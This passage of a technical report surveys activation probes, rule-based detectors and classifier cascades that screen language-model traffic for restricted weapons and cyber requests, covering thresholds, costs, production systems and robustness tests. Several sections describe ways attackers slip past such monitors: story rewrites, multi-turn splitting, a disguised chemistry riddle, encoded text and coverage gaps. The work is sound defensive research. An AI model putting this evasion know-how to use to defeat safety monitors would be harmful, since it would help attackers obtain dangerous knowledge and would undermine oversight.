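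A developer who wants an adjustable score can use the geometric mean of the probabilities of the required elements. For the tax rule, probabilities of 0.9 for taxation and 0.8 for a threat give a score of √(0.9 × 0.8) ≈ 0.85. If the threat's probability is only 0.05, the score falls to 0.21, while an ordinary average would be 0.475.

### How well GAVEL worked

Rozenfeld and colleagues tested nine categories of misuse, including phishing, attacks on databases, racist content and three kinds of scam. None involved weapons. For each category they generated 150 harmful conversations, 50 of which were used to set thresholds, and 500 innocent conversations on closely related subjects.

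With Mistral-7B as the guarded model, GAVEL had an average AUROC of 0.99 and flagged under 1% of the innocent conversations on related topics. A classifier trained to recognise the nine categories directly had an AUROC of 0.97 but flagged 7% of these conversations, including 35% of those related to phishing. Every competing method flagged an innocent SQL tutorial, probably because the assistant mentioned that a query could return arbitrary results. GAVEL did not flag it, because its rule requires the model to be writing a query with faulty syntax.

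The comparison with the trained classifier is less informative than it looks, because that classifier had seen 9,000 harmful conversations in training and no innocent ones. A probe trained with hard negatives would probably have raised fewer false alarms. On ordinary conversations, the trained classifier actually did better:

| Source of ordinary conversations | Flagged by GAVEL | Flagged by the trained classifier |
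|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | 8.8% | 3% |
| DialogSum | 0.8% | 0% |

At the UltraChat rate, a million ordinary conversations would produce 88,000 false alarms. Broad rules may partly explain this. For example, the rule for election propaganda requires only content creation and electoral politics, so a school essay about voting could satisfy it.

GAVEL's false positive rates also vary between its tests. For online shopping scams, the rate is 0% in the main comparison, 4% in a comparison with GPT-4 and 14% in an experiment that tested which activations to read. In that experiment, detectors that read attention outputs caught 95.5% of misuse on average, compared with 82.3% for those that read activations inside the MLP. In most of the tests by He and colleagues, however, MLP outputs worked better.

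GPT-4.1 generated both the training texts and the main test conversations, so outside data is a better test. On four samples from public datasets, GAVEL used automatically written elements and rules and caught 97% of examples of political risk, 91% and 98% of two kinds of hate speech, and 76% of phishing guidance. Rozenfeld and colleagues give no false positive rates for these samples.

Trained only on English texts, GAVEL caught between 86% and 98% of harmful conversations in Spanish and Mandarin in four categories, about the same as in English. GPT-4, which judged only the text, and GAVEL both caught about 94% of harmful English conversations on average. When the researchers mixed large amounts of harmless chat into the harmful conversations, GPT-4's average fell to 23%, while GAVEL's stayed at 94%. It probably helped that GAVEL keeps track of elements that have already appeared, so later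 chat cannot erase them. GAVEL added less than 1% to the time Mistral-7B took per token.

### When to use each kind

If a developer has labelled examples, even a few dozen, the evidence favours an ordinary probe. The results from Kantamneni and colleagues give little reason to expect SAE features to make up for a small training set. A developer who already has an SAE for the model can still use its features to look for flaws in the data.

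Individual neurons are useful as detectors when a new category has just come up and nobody has collected examples. A developer could monitor a few well-chosen neurons for a short time, have people review the flagged conversations, and use the results to train a probe. The training set should also include other examples, because the flagged conversations would leave out whatever the neurons missed.

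Rules suit policies that depend on both subject and action, particularly when an auditor needs to know why an answer was stopped. For weapons knowledge, a developer might combine an element for nerve agents with one for giving step-by-step instructions. GAVEL's false alarms on ordinary conversations make it a poor choice for blocking answers by itself. Its elements could instead help explain alarms from a more accurate probe by showing a reviewer which concepts were present and at which tokens.

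None of the three works well for a secret such as a customer's password. A model may have a general feature for passwords, but it is unlikely to have one for a random string it has never seen. Searching the answer for the string is simpler, but this misses a password that the model has encoded or spelled out in words.

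## Setting the threshold and working with text classifiers

Restricted requests are so rare that even a fairly accurate probe's alarms are almost all false. Suppose a model handles 10 million exchanges a day and 100 of them are restricted. A probe with a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1% catches 90 restricted exchanges but also flags about 100,000 harmless ones, so only about one alarm in 1,100 is correct.

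The general rule is

odds after an alarm = odds before × TPR / FPR

Here the odds before an alarm are 1 to 100,000 and TPR/FPR is 90, so the odds after an alarm are 90 to 100,000. For half of the alarms to be correct at the same TPR, the FPR would have to fall to 0.0009%. Researchers usually test probes at FPRs of 0.1% to 1%.

An FPR that low is hard to measure. If a detector flags none of 10,000 innocent test conversations, its true FPR could still be as high as 0.03% (at 95% confidence), which would mean 3,000 false alarms a day. It therefore helps to run a new detector on live traffic for a while without blocking anything (a shadow deployment).

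### Passing suspicious cases on

A cascade makes the false alarms manageable. The probe screens every exchange and passes those it flags to a text classifier, which uses more compute and makes the final decision. Suppose the classifier also has a TPR of 90% and an FPR of 1%, and that its errors are independent of the probe's. It then flags 81 restricted exchanges and 1,000 innocent ones out of the 100,090 that the probe flagged. About one alarm in 13 is now correct, and the classifier has processed only 1% of the traffic.

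Assuming that the two detectors make independent errors is optimistic, because a lecture on the history of nerve agents might mislead both. If the classifier repeated a fifth of the probe's false alarms, 20,000 would remain, so a probe works best with a detector that makes different mistakes.

The cascade also catches 9 fewer restricted exchanges than the probe alone, and it can never catch one that the probe doesn't pass on. The developer can compensate by setting the probe's threshold much lower than if the probe blocked answers itself. The probe might then pass on 5% of innocent traffic and 98 of the 100 restricted exchanges. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that relying on the probe in this way is a bigger weakness against attackers than in ordinary tests, because an attacker who can reliably fool the probe never has to get past the stronger second stage.

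### Choosing the threshold

To choose a threshold, a developer has to decide how many false alarms are worth one more catch. Kramár and colleagues put this decision into a weighted error:

weighted error = Σ_i w_i × error_i / Σ_i w_i

Each error_i is the error rate on one dataset. The weight is 50 for false alarms on ordinary traffic, 5 for missed attacks and 2 for false alarms on hard negatives. The table applies these weights to three hypothetical thresholds, using one dataset of each kind.

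| Threshold | Ordinary prompts flagged | Hard negatives flagged | Attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 1% | 15% | 8% | 2.11% |
| Middle | 0.2% | 8% | 14% | 1.68% |
| High | 0.05% | 3% | 30% | 2.78% |

The middle threshold gives (50 × 0.2 + 2 × 8 + 5 × 14)/57 = 1.68, the lowest of the three.

The tenfold weight on false alarms makes wrongly flagging 1% of ordinary traffic count as much as missing 10% of attacks. With 10 million exchanges and 100 attacks a day, that equates 100,000 false alarms with 10 missed attacks, or 10,000 false alarms with each missed attack. With 10,000 attacks a day, the same weights would equate each missed attack with only 100 false alarms. A developer who borrows the weights should check what they imply for its own traffic and for the harm in question.

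The data used to set the threshold matters as much as the weights. Google's validation data contained only ordinary short prompts and short attacks, so the weight for hard negatives affected the test scores but not the choice of threshold. Anthropic sets its thresholds on WildChat, usually so that they flag 0.1% of conversations. Two systems that Cunningham, Wei and colleagues calibrated this way refused 0.073% and 0.038% of queries on live traffic, so WildChat was only a rough guide to the real rate.

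The right threshold also depends on who is asking. If one exchange in 100 from a group of suspicious accounts is restricted, about 48% of the alarms from the probe in the example would be correct for that group. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a similar idea in trained refusals, where the model can refuse a broader range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk.

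A developer can also start with a strict detector and relax it later. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked, including a "safety margin" of questions that were very likely harmless. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company then narrowed the block by revising the classifier's rulebook, with comments from experts, and retraining the classifier. In testing, about 85% fewer biology requests were handed to a weaker model after this change. Anthropic reports that the new classifier still generally catches harmful and dual-use requests, but gives no figures for misses. Unlike raising the threshold, retraining can reduce false alarms without adding misses, if it helps the classifier separate harmful requests from harmless ones.

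A cascade needs at least one more threshold, and Google's version has two for the probe alone. The system treats a prompt as innocent if the probe's score is at or below the lower threshold, and as an attack if the score is at or above the upper one. A language model decides the cases in between. With thresholds of −3 and 5, for instance, a prompt scoring −6 would pass, one scoring 7 would be flagged, and one scoring 1 would go to the language model.

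Blocking exchanges that score above the upper threshold without checking them with the language model is useful if the probe detects some attacks that the language model misses. But it also blocks any innocent exchanges that score that high. If 0.01% of innocent exchanges did, the developer with 10 million exchanges a day would block 1,000 of them. Because so few exchanges score above the threshold, sending them to the language model as well would add little to the cost.

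### What a cascade costs

Cunningham, Peng and colleagues calculate the cost of a cascade as

total cost = first-stage cost + f × second-stage cost

where f is the share of harmless inputs passed to the second stage. They leave out harmful inputs because these make up a negligible share of real traffic.

As an illustration, if a probe uses 0.1% as much computation as the guarded model, a large text classifier uses 25%, and the probe passes on 5% of traffic, the total is 0.1% + 0.05 × 25% = 1.35%. This is about an eighteenth of the computation needed to run the classifier on all traffic. With a small text classifier using 2% as the first stage instead, the total would be 3.25%, most of it from the first stage. The probe's relative advantage is therefore greatest when little traffic is passed on.

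Anthropic's later systems fit this formula well. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues first built a cascade of two text classifiers. The smaller one used about a third as much compute as the larger and passed about 10% of traffic on to it. If the larger classifier uses 1 unit of compute per exchange, the total is 0.33 + 0.10 × 1 = 0.43 units, and the first stage accounts for 77% of it, which matches the share they report. Replacing the smaller classifier with a probe removes almost all of the first stage's compute. The new system passes on 5.5% of traffic, so it uses about 0.055 units, roughly an eighth of the old total. They report the same eightfold reduction.

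Cunningham, Peng and colleagues tested a cascade whose second stage was a classifier as large as the guarded model. With a probe as the first stage, the cascade used less than a tenth of the compute needed to run this classifier on everything, without a significant loss in accuracy. A copy of the guarded model's last layer, retrained as a classifier, also worked well as the first stage. It was generally more accurate than the probe, but the probe was better when the whole system had to use less than 5% of the largest model's compute.

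A probe can score each token while the model writes, but a separate classifier adds a delay of at least one pass through its own network. A cascade limits this delay to the exchanges that go to the second stage.

### How accurate probes are next to text classifiers

In Google's tests, the selected probe had a weighted error of 2.64%, compared with 2.04% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.21% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and 3.71% for the smaller Flash Lite. Even the best probe in the results table, the attention probe trained on long prompts, had an error of 2.38%, so no probe beat Flash or Pro, though the probes cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run. Kramár and colleagues write that one version of the selected probe outperformed all the language models, but their table gives that version an error of 2.50%.

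The totals hide large differences between datasets.

| Test | Selected probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary short prompts flagged | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Long innocent prompts flagged | 1.23% | 0.7% |
| Short hard negatives flagged | 6.71% | 14.09% |
| Multi-turn hard negatives flagged | 11.48% | 19.67% |
| Short attacks missed | 8.58% | 8.58% |
| Long attacks missed | 3.03% | 6.06% |
| Multi-turn attacks missed | 26.25% | 13.51% |
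| Attacks in known jailbreaks missed | 2.41% | 8.74% |
| Attacks rewritten as stories missed | 42.46% | 20.65% |

Flash missed about half as many attacks as the probe when the harm was spread over several turns or hidden in a story. The probe missed fewer long attacks and known jailbreaks, and it raised fewer false alarms on legitimate security questions. Applying the stated weights once to each row gives an error of 3.1% for Flash and 4.2% for the probe. These figures differ from the published totals, which must involve a further step, such as grouping the data differently, but Flash has the lower error in both.

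This comparison may understate what text classifiers can do. The Gemini classifiers worked from a fixed instruction and had no training on the task, while the probe was trained on examples of attacks. The classifiers also returned only yes or no, so the researchers could not adjust a threshold to suit the weights. The researchers tried eight other instructions without a significant improvement.

He and colleagues compared their probe with a classifier they made by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B to label exchanges. The fine-tuning method adds about 90 million parameters to the model, while their probe for the same model has 262,000. The table gives the log-space AUROC for each.

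| Subject | Probe | Fine-tuned classifier |
|---|---|---|
| Biology | 0.822 | 0.824 |
| Chemistry | 0.763 | 0.664 |
| General high-stakes conversations | 0.665 | 0.740 |

The probe and the classifier performed equally well on biology, the probe did much better on chemistry, and the classifier did much better on general high-stakes conversations. He and colleagues suggest that streaming probes did worse on the general conversations because these were short and had vague labelling rules. In another experiment, they report a higher chemistry score for the probe, 0.817, so the size of its lead on chemistry is uncertain. The chemistry training data was entirely synthetic, and a large classifier may have learned more of its quirks than a linear probe could, though He and colleagues did not test this.

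In Anthropic's 2025 study by Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, the better probes ranked between text classifiers that use 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. The single retrained layer performed about as well as a classifier using 25%, but needed only 4.25% in an illustrative calculation. Retraining more layers, up to 16, brought no clear improvement. Retraining one layer is therefore a good intermediate option for a developer who can spare slightly more compute than a probe needs.

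The newer probe from Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, which reads all layers of Claude Sonnet 4, did better still. When every detector was set to flag 0.1% of WildChat, it stopped more attacks than the smaller of their two text classifiers and almost as many as the larger, which was based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged more harmless scientific requests.

### Reading the answer as well as the prompt

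A probe that runs only on the prompt has to predict what the model will do, while an output filter can check what the model wrote. The filter can therefore let a refusal through and stop a dangerous answer to a prompt that looked harmless. Google's probes covered only prompts, so the results don't show how much covering the answers too would have improved detection.

An output filter has a different weakness: it can miss answers that make sense only together with the prompt. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues give the example of a riddle about making hydrochloric acid. The prompt replaces the chemicals' names with poetic phrases and gives clues to their meaning, such as who first isolated one of them. The answer uses only the poetic phrases, so on its own it looks like a fanciful story, but a reader who has the clues can translate it.

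An exchange classifier first checks the prompt, then checks the answer in batches of tokens as the model writes it, using the whole conversation as context each time. Storing the results for earlier text avoids processing the conversation again for every batch. The classifier Anthropic had trained on prompts also worked well on exchanges, so Anthropic did not need a new training method.

In human red-teaming, attackers found serious weaknesses in the exchange classifier less than half as often per attempt as in separate prompt and output classifiers. However, the exchange classifier used about 50% more compute because a larger model now had to process the answers. The extra compute gave Anthropic a reason to try cascades.

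A probe that runs during the answer also uses the prompt without extra processing, because the guarded model's activations already combine the two. It is therefore a natural first stage for an exchange classifier.

### Combining the two scores

A cascade can discard the probe's score once the text classifier takes over, or it can use both scores in the final decision. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues tried averaging the scores before the sigmoid:

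z = α × z_probe + (1 − α) × z_classifier

Suppose α is 0.55 and the system refuses when z is above 0. An innocent chemistry lecture scores +2 on the probe because of its technical terms, but −4 on the classifier. The combined score is z = 0.55 × 2 − 0.45 × 4 = −0.7, so the answer continues. A disguised request scores +3 on the probe and −1 on the classifier, which gives z = +1.2 and a refusal. A rule that refused only when both scores exceeded 0 would have let that request through.

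Averaging helps most when the detectors make different mistakes, and Anthropic's probe agrees less with a text classifier than two text classifiers do with each other. On red-team exchanges, averaging the probe with the Haiku-based classifier stopped substantially more attacks than either did alone. Averaging the two text classifiers helped only modestly, even though it took more compute. The researchers chose the best weight α for each pair on the test data, which slightly inflates the results for all the combinations. But equal weights worked almost as well for the probe and classifier, so the choice of α probably doesn't explain that pair's larger gain.

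The same effect can make a cascade more accurate than its best component, even without averaging. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues found that a cascade sometimes slightly outperformed its large second-stage classifier alone. They think the first stage, set to a low threshold, removed many exchanges that the large classifier would have flagged wrongly and few that it would have flagged correctly.

Kramár and colleagues at Google likewise achieved their lowest error by using Gemini 2.5 Flash to classify only the cases in which the probe was uncertain, about 8% of the total. This cascade did better than the probe or Flash alone. Deferring more cases raised the error again, presumably because Flash then changed too many correct classifications. Pairing the probe with Flash also worked better at every cost than pairing it with the more expensive Gemini 2.5 Pro, although the estimate ignored the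 cost of Pro's reasoning.

The researchers also report that a cascade can beat Flash at about one-fiftieth of its cost. This probably refers to a setting with fewer deferrals, since sending 8% of average-length prompts to Flash would cost about a twelfth as much as sending them all. The size of the gain is uncertain because the error bars are wide and overlap for most settings. The researchers also used the test results to find the best share of prompts to defer.

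### Systems in production

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues built a production system that combines these methods. A linear probe reads Claude Sonnet 4.5's activations throughout every exchange. When the probe's score passes a threshold, a text classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5 evaluates the exchange. The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. In a shadow deployment from 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, the probe sent about 5.5% of traffic to the classifier, and the system flagged 0.05% of traffic for refusal.

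The table compares it with Anthropic's earlier designs. Compute is relative to the first one.

| System | Compute | Live queries refused |
|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and output classifiers | 100% | 0.073% |
| One exchange classifier | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade of two text classifiers | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe, then text classifier | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system uses about a fortieth of the compute of the single exchange classifier. A newer classifier and more efficient software account for roughly a factor of three of that reduction, and the cascade and the probe account for the rest. Both previous designs refused fewer queries than the final system, so the probe did not reduce refusals. The final system's refusal rate is still much lower than the 0.38% that Anthropic reported for its original classifiers in 2025.

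At these rates, 550,000 of the example's 10 million daily exchanges would go to the classifier, and 5,000 would be refused. If 100 exchanges are restricted, at least 98% of the refusals are mistakes, but these affect only about one exchange in 2,000. A developer may accept that rate to avoid giving help with a weapon.

In other production systems, the first stage detects the conversation's topic. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe OpenAI's safeguards for biology as a fast topic classifier followed by a check that uses more compute. The cybersecurity probe for Claude Fable 5.1 also selects by topic. A topic detector sends more innocent traffic to the second stage, but an attacker has to hide the topic as well as the harmful purpose to get past it.

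OpenAI added its activation classifiers for cyber abuse with GPT-5.6. For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, it built on these safeguards and put more work into the model's own refusals and into detecting abuse across several conversations. Astra refused 91.5% of requests in OpenAI's cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Better refusals leave fewer attacks for the detectors to catch, but the remaining attacks may be more skilful.

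### After an alarm

Anthropic hands many flagged requests to a weaker model, though simply stopping the answer would be easier. When a biology classifier flags a request to Fable 5, for example, Claude Opus 5 answers it. Opus 5 is less capable in biology than Fable 5, so it can help a student while giving an attacker less help. At Fable 5's launch, when the substitute was Opus 4.8, these handoffs happened in less than 5% of sessions on average, according to Natural20's *Mythos 5 just got released*. Businesses using Anthropic's API got a blocked response unless they set up a substitute themselves.

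The response affects where the threshold should be. Stopping an exchange makes sense if

probability of harm × cost of a miss > probability of innocence × cost of a false alarm

If the odds that an alarm is correct are 1 to 1,111, refusing is worthwhile on average only when a miss does more than 1,111 times as much harm as a wrongful refusal. If a weaker model answers the flagged request adequately instead, a false alarm might do the user only a tenth as much harm. A miss then needs to be only about 111 times as harmful as a wrongful refusal, so the developer can set a lower threshold. Suspending an account harms an innocent user more than a refusal does, so it needs stronger evidence.

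Human review can supply that evidence, but only for a small number of cases. A reviewer who spends three minutes on each case can check 160 in an eight-hour day. The 100,000 false alarms in the first example would need 625 reviewers, while 5,000 refusals would need about 32. Developers therefore need to filter cases automatically before people review them.

Those filters can also remove real cases. Anthropic monitors its own staff's use of AI for misbehaviour by the models, and researchers read about 50 of the resulting cases a week. *Anthropic Risk Report* (thezvi, 2026), a commentary on the company's August 2026 report, says that the second filtering stage cuts false positives by a factor of about 185, but that in two instances it also removed most of the true positives. This monitoring targets misbehaviour rather than weapons knowledge, but a cascade for restricted knowledge could fail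 in the same way. A developer can check for this by having people read a random sample of the cases the second stage dismissed.

An alarm can also interrupt multi-step work. OpenAI warns that its safeguards may slow, pause or stop legitimate tasks, including defensive security work and long jobs with no obvious connection to cybersecurity. It uses a separate monitor for unauthorised actions by the model. When this monitor pauses a task in ChatGPT or Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, the user may be able to review the action and continue, but in the API the task stops. Letting the user decide is reasonable when the model has exceeded its instructions, but it would make little sense when the user is the suspected attacker.

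### Traffic that bypasses the detector

A detector's true positive rate applies only to the traffic it processes. Anthropic's August 2026 risk report disclosed a large gap in coverage, which Constantin (2026) describes in *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. From May 2025 to April 2026, the company's classifiers for biological weapons did not run on the platforms where contractors chat with models and rate the answers. About 50,000 people had access to these platforms and produced around 133 million exchanges.

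The cause was a software flag meant for internal use, which turned off both the blocking and the logging of alarms, so nobody could find suspicious exchanges later without going back to the raw transcripts. Outside vendors had vetted the contractors, and many of those vendors could not have screened out even the less capable attackers Anthropic plans for. Anthropic acknowledged that such an attacker could probably have got a job with one of them.

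Anthropic later had Claude Sonnet 5 check every message people sent during the period. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk, of which 757 came from Anthropic's own teams. All but 62 of the rest were deliberate red-teaming. Those 62 amount to about one in 2 million exchanges, which again suggests that real cases may be rare. But the count may be too low, because Sonnet 5 could only flag what it recognised.

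The same report describes a smaller gap, in which a few contractors obtained a key that gave them unrestricted access to Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic reviewed the logs and judged the risk low. Its main concern about the larger gap was that similar mistakes might exist elsewhere. thezvi concludes that someone who claims to have beaten the classifiers may well have found a way around them rather than a jailbreak.

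Random gaps in a detector's coverage reduce protection in proportion to their size. A detector with a TPR of 90% that covers 95% of traffic catches about 86% of all restricted exchanges. But an attacker who knows about a gap can send every request through it, and the detector then catches none of them.

A developer can look for gaps by regularly testing every route to the model with harmless messages that should trigger the detector, and by checking the alarm rate on each route. The contractor platforms handled roughly 400,000 exchanges a day, so at a flag rate of 0.05% they should have produced about 200 alarms daily. A count of zero would have been a clear warning, provided that the switch that turns off blocking did not also turn off the recording of alarms.

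## Testing on reworded, encoded and innocent-but-similar text

A probe's measured error rates hold only for text that resembles the test data. Users will write in many other ways, so a developer should change the test text in controlled steps and measure the error rates again each time. The table lists six such tests.

| Test | What changes | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|
| New datasets | Who wrote the prompts, and why | The probe misses harmful prompts from a new source, or flags innocent ones |
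| Paraphrase | The wording of a request, but not its meaning | A reworded restricted request scores below the threshold |
| Translation | The language | The probe catches a request in English but misses it in Hindi |
| Encoded text | The characters | The model can read and answer a coded request, but the probe scores it as innocent |
| Innocent text with alarming words | The meaning, but not the vocabulary | "How can I kill a Python process?" sets off the alarm |
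| A changed model | The model that supplies the activations | Restricted requests no longer score higher than innocent ones, or all scores shift |

None of these tests involves an attacker who designs prompts to defeat the probe. Very long prompts need a separate test, because results on them depend mainly on how the probe combines its scores for individual tokens.

### New datasets

Wang and colleagues trained probes on pairs of public prompt collections, using at most 500 prompts from each. The probes, which read only the last token in the model's last layer, were more than 98% accurate on familiar prompts but did badly on new ones. The table shows some of the results on three unfamiliar collections: HarmBench and AdvBench, which contain harmful requests, and Dolly, which contains everyday instructions.

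| Model | Harmful training set | HarmBench caught | AdvBench caught | Dolly flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | BeaverTailsEval | 29.0% | 41.7% | 14.0% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 7.5% | 15.2% | 5.8% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | BeaverTailsEval | 13.0% | 16.7% | 14.4% |
| Gemma-3-27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 0.0% | 1.2% | 10.2% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | BeaverTailsEval | 30.5% | 43.4% | 16.0% |

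Across seven models, the probes caught less than 35% of the harmful prompts in 25 of 28 tests. Probes on larger models did not consistently do better. Probes trained on BeaverTailsEval always caught more than those trained on ForbiddenQuestions, but they also flagged more of Dolly, so part of their advantage came from flagging more prompts of every kind.

Changing the layer made little difference. Probes on the first, middle and last layers caught between 23% and 46% of AdvBench. Probes on base models, which aren't trained to follow instructions or refuse, did about as well as probes on the chat versions. But all these probes were trained on the same two narrow collections, which a word-count classifier could separate almost as well.

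Broader training data helps a lot. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, also trained probes on the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B, at the last token of the user's message, but used 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts. These include harmful requests, jailbreaks, innocent text and prompt injections, which are instructions hidden in material the model processes, such as an email. For each test, Fomin trained a probe on 17 of the datasets and measured it on the remaining one.

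When trained without AdvBench, Fomin's probe still caught 90.8% of it. The best result for the same model in the tests by Wang and colleagues was 41.7%. When trained without Dolly, the probe flagged only 0.4% of that dataset. Narrow training therefore explains much of the earlier failure. The probe caught only 42.8% of HarmBench, but reading a slightly later token, at the end of the formatting that precedes the answer, raised this to 65%, so the choice of token also matters.

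Random splits hide such failures. In Fomin's tests, the probe had an AUROC of 0.996 on random parts of the same datasets, but only 0.912 when whole datasets were left out of training. Across four models, the drop was between 8.0 and 16.5 percentage points. A simple classifier could also identify which dataset a prompt came from 89% of the time, using only the activations. Six of the datasets contain only malicious prompts and five contain only innocent ones, so recognising the dataset is often enough to get the label right.

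Fomin tried seven standard remedies, and none closed the gap. Removing the 16 directions in the activations that best identify the dataset reduced accuracy by 1.75 points, while removing 16 random directions had almost no effect. The directions that identify a dataset therefore seem to overlap with those that indicate harm, so a developer cannot simply delete them to stop the probe from using dataset identity as a shortcut.

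Probes are still often tested on data similar to their training data. In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) report F1 scores of 99%, 83% and 84% on held-out parts of three datasets they had also used for training. For the 99% score, they used only the plain requests from a jailbreak collection.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found that probes can do much better on unfamiliar data. The researchers trained probes on about 8,000 artificial examples and tested them on six outside datasets, including medical notes, conversations about mental health and tasks in which a model uses software tools. The probes' mean AUROC was 0.916 with Llama-3.3-70B, 0.913 with Gemma-3-27B and 0.887 with Llama-3.1-8B. A word-count classifier trained on the same examples did far worse.

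Several differences from the study by Wang and colleagues could explain this. The high-stakes probes read a middle layer and combined all the tokens. Their training examples varied in subject, tone, length and language, and the researchers had removed those that a word-count classifier could label from giveaway words such as "trivial". The test was also easier in one respect, because the researchers discarded cases that GPT-4o rated as ambiguous. High stakes may also be easier to detect than harmful intent, since the subject of a conversation often indicates how much is at stake.

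### When the ranking survives but the threshold fails

The two studies also report different measures. Wang and colleagues counted how many prompts scored above a fixed threshold. The other study reports AUROC, which measures only how often a harmful prompt scores higher than an innocent one.

Suppose a probe scores three harmful prompts 2, 3 and 4 on familiar data, and three innocent ones −4, −3 and −2. A threshold of 0 separates them perfectly. On a new dataset, every score is 3.5 lower, so the harmful prompts score −1.5, −0.5 and 0.5, and the innocent ones −7.5, −6.5 and −5.5. The AUROC is still 1, but with the threshold still at 0, the probe detects only one of the three harmful prompts.

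Scores shift like this between real datasets. In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, Tsatsos (2026) trained probes for four models on XSTest, a set of 450 prompts in which harmless and harmful requests share the same alarming words. A threshold that caught 90% of XSTest's harmful prompts caught 19% to 34% of the harmful prompts in another dataset, OR-Bench. Part of this drop may come from setting the threshold on XSTest, because the probes had trained on all of it. They probably gave its harmful prompts unusually high scores, which would make the threshold too strict for new text.

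The high-stakes probes had a similar problem. Their estimates of the stakes tended to be lower than GPT-4o's, by an amount that depended on the dataset. In Fomin's tests, the best threshold also varied widely from one left-out dataset to the next.

A shifted threshold can explain only part of the poor results that Wang and colleagues found. In nine of their 14 combinations of model and training set, the probe flagged a larger share of Dolly's innocent prompts than of HarmBench's harmful ones. A probe that ranks prompts well would normally flag a larger share of the harmful ones at any threshold, so these probes must have ranked the prompts poorly.

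The published rates allow a rough estimate of how poor. If harmful and innocent scores both follow bell curves with the same spread, then

AUROC = Φ((z(TPR) − z(FPR)) / √2)

where Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x, and z is its inverse. The Llama-3.1-8B probe trained on BeaverTailsEval caught 29% of HarmBench and flagged 14% of Dolly, which gives Φ((−0.55 + 1.08)/1.41), or about 0.65. For AdvBench, the same calculation gives 0.73. Both are well below 0.91, so a better threshold would not have made these probes as good as the high-stakes ones.

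A detector with a high average AUROC can still miss many cases when false positives must be rare. At a false positive rate of 1%, the best high-stakes probe caught only 43% of cases, and the best language model in the comparison caught 55%. The researchers concluded that neither could block answers by itself.

Labelled examples from the setting where a probe will run can improve both its ranking of cases and its threshold. In *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, further training on 32 such examples improved the probes' ranking, and with more examples the probes ranked cases better than a prompted Llama-3.3-70B. The original artificial training data still helped when 256 examples from the setting were available, so a developer should add the new examples to the original data rather than replace it.

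### Paraphrase

A good probe should give a restricted request about the same score when someone rewords it. It should also give a low score to an innocent request that uses the same phrasing as a restricted one.

Wang and colleagues tested whether probes can tell harmful prompts from harmless ones that look similar. They had GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of each prompt with harmless words while keeping its grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes trained on the original prompts wrongly flagged 63% to 92% of the harmless versions, depending on the model and dataset.

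GPT-4o then reworded the cleaned prompts without changing their harmless meaning. Most of the false alarms disappeared, so the phrasing had caused them. The share of cleaned AdvBench prompts that the probe flagged fell from 79% to 4% with Llama-3.1-8B and from 74% to 0.2% with Qwen2.5-14B.

However, the reworded prompts may have scored low just because they differed from the training phrases, not because the probes detected harmless meaning. These probes also gave low scores to most unfamiliar harmful prompts. Some of the cleaned prompts were also odd, because GPT-4o was told to use similar-sounding replacements.

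Wang and colleagues did not reword the harmful prompts themselves, so their results don't show whether paraphrasing causes misses. The closest evidence is from Google's tests, where the selected Gemini probe missed 42% of attack requests rewritten as stories but only 9% of short, direct ones. A story changes much more than the wording, so a simple paraphrase would probably cause fewer misses.

*Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* found, more encouragingly, that probes trained on examples in one tone, length or style worked about as well on examples in another. But GPT-4o wrote all the examples from the same set of situations, and none of the tests was specifically about weapons.

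A developer can fill this gap by generating several paraphrases of each restricted request and checking that each keeps the original meaning. The share of requests for which at least one version gets past the probe is more informative than the average miss rate, since a user can try again. If each paraphrase had an independent 10% chance of getting past the probe, there would be a 41% chance that at least one of five did.

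### Translation

Probes seem to work well on translated text. He et al. trained probes to detect biological weapons requests using only English exchanges, and compared them with probes trained on the same number of exchanges in many languages. They tested both sets of probes on Anthropic's red-teaming exchanges and ordinary conversations, split by language.

| Probe | Training languages | AUROC, English | AUROC, other languages |
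|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax | English only | 0.9982 | 0.9964 |
| Softmax | All | 0.9975 | 0.9977 |
| Mean of the highest windows | English only | 0.9988 | 0.9966 |
| Mean of the highest windows | All | 0.9983 | 0.9974 |

Training only on English lowered the AUROC for other languages by about 0.001. The high-stakes probes also transferred between English, French, German and Hindi without a significant loss of accuracy. Trained probes seem less tied to one language than some individual SAE features. The "living room" feature, for example, did not respond to the French phrase.

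Plain AUROC can hide poor detection at low FPRs. In the extreme case, a probe with an AUROC of 0.9966 could catch nothing at FPRs below 0.34%, where many production detectors operate. He and colleagues give no log-space scores for this test and no results for individual languages, so a developer should measure the TPR at the working threshold for each language, especially those in which the model is weak.

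### Encoded text

He and colleagues also tested whether a probe can detect restricted biology requests written in code. They used five codes that are rare in ordinary training text, so Llama-3.1-8B could not read them at first. They then left the probe unchanged and taught the model each code by training it further on ordinary conversations in that code and on examples that explained its rules.

| Text | Can the model read it? | AUROC |
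|---|---|---|
| Plain text | Yes | 0.9990 |
| Coded text, original model | No | About 0.6 |
| Coded text, after the model has learned the code | Yes | 0.9885 |

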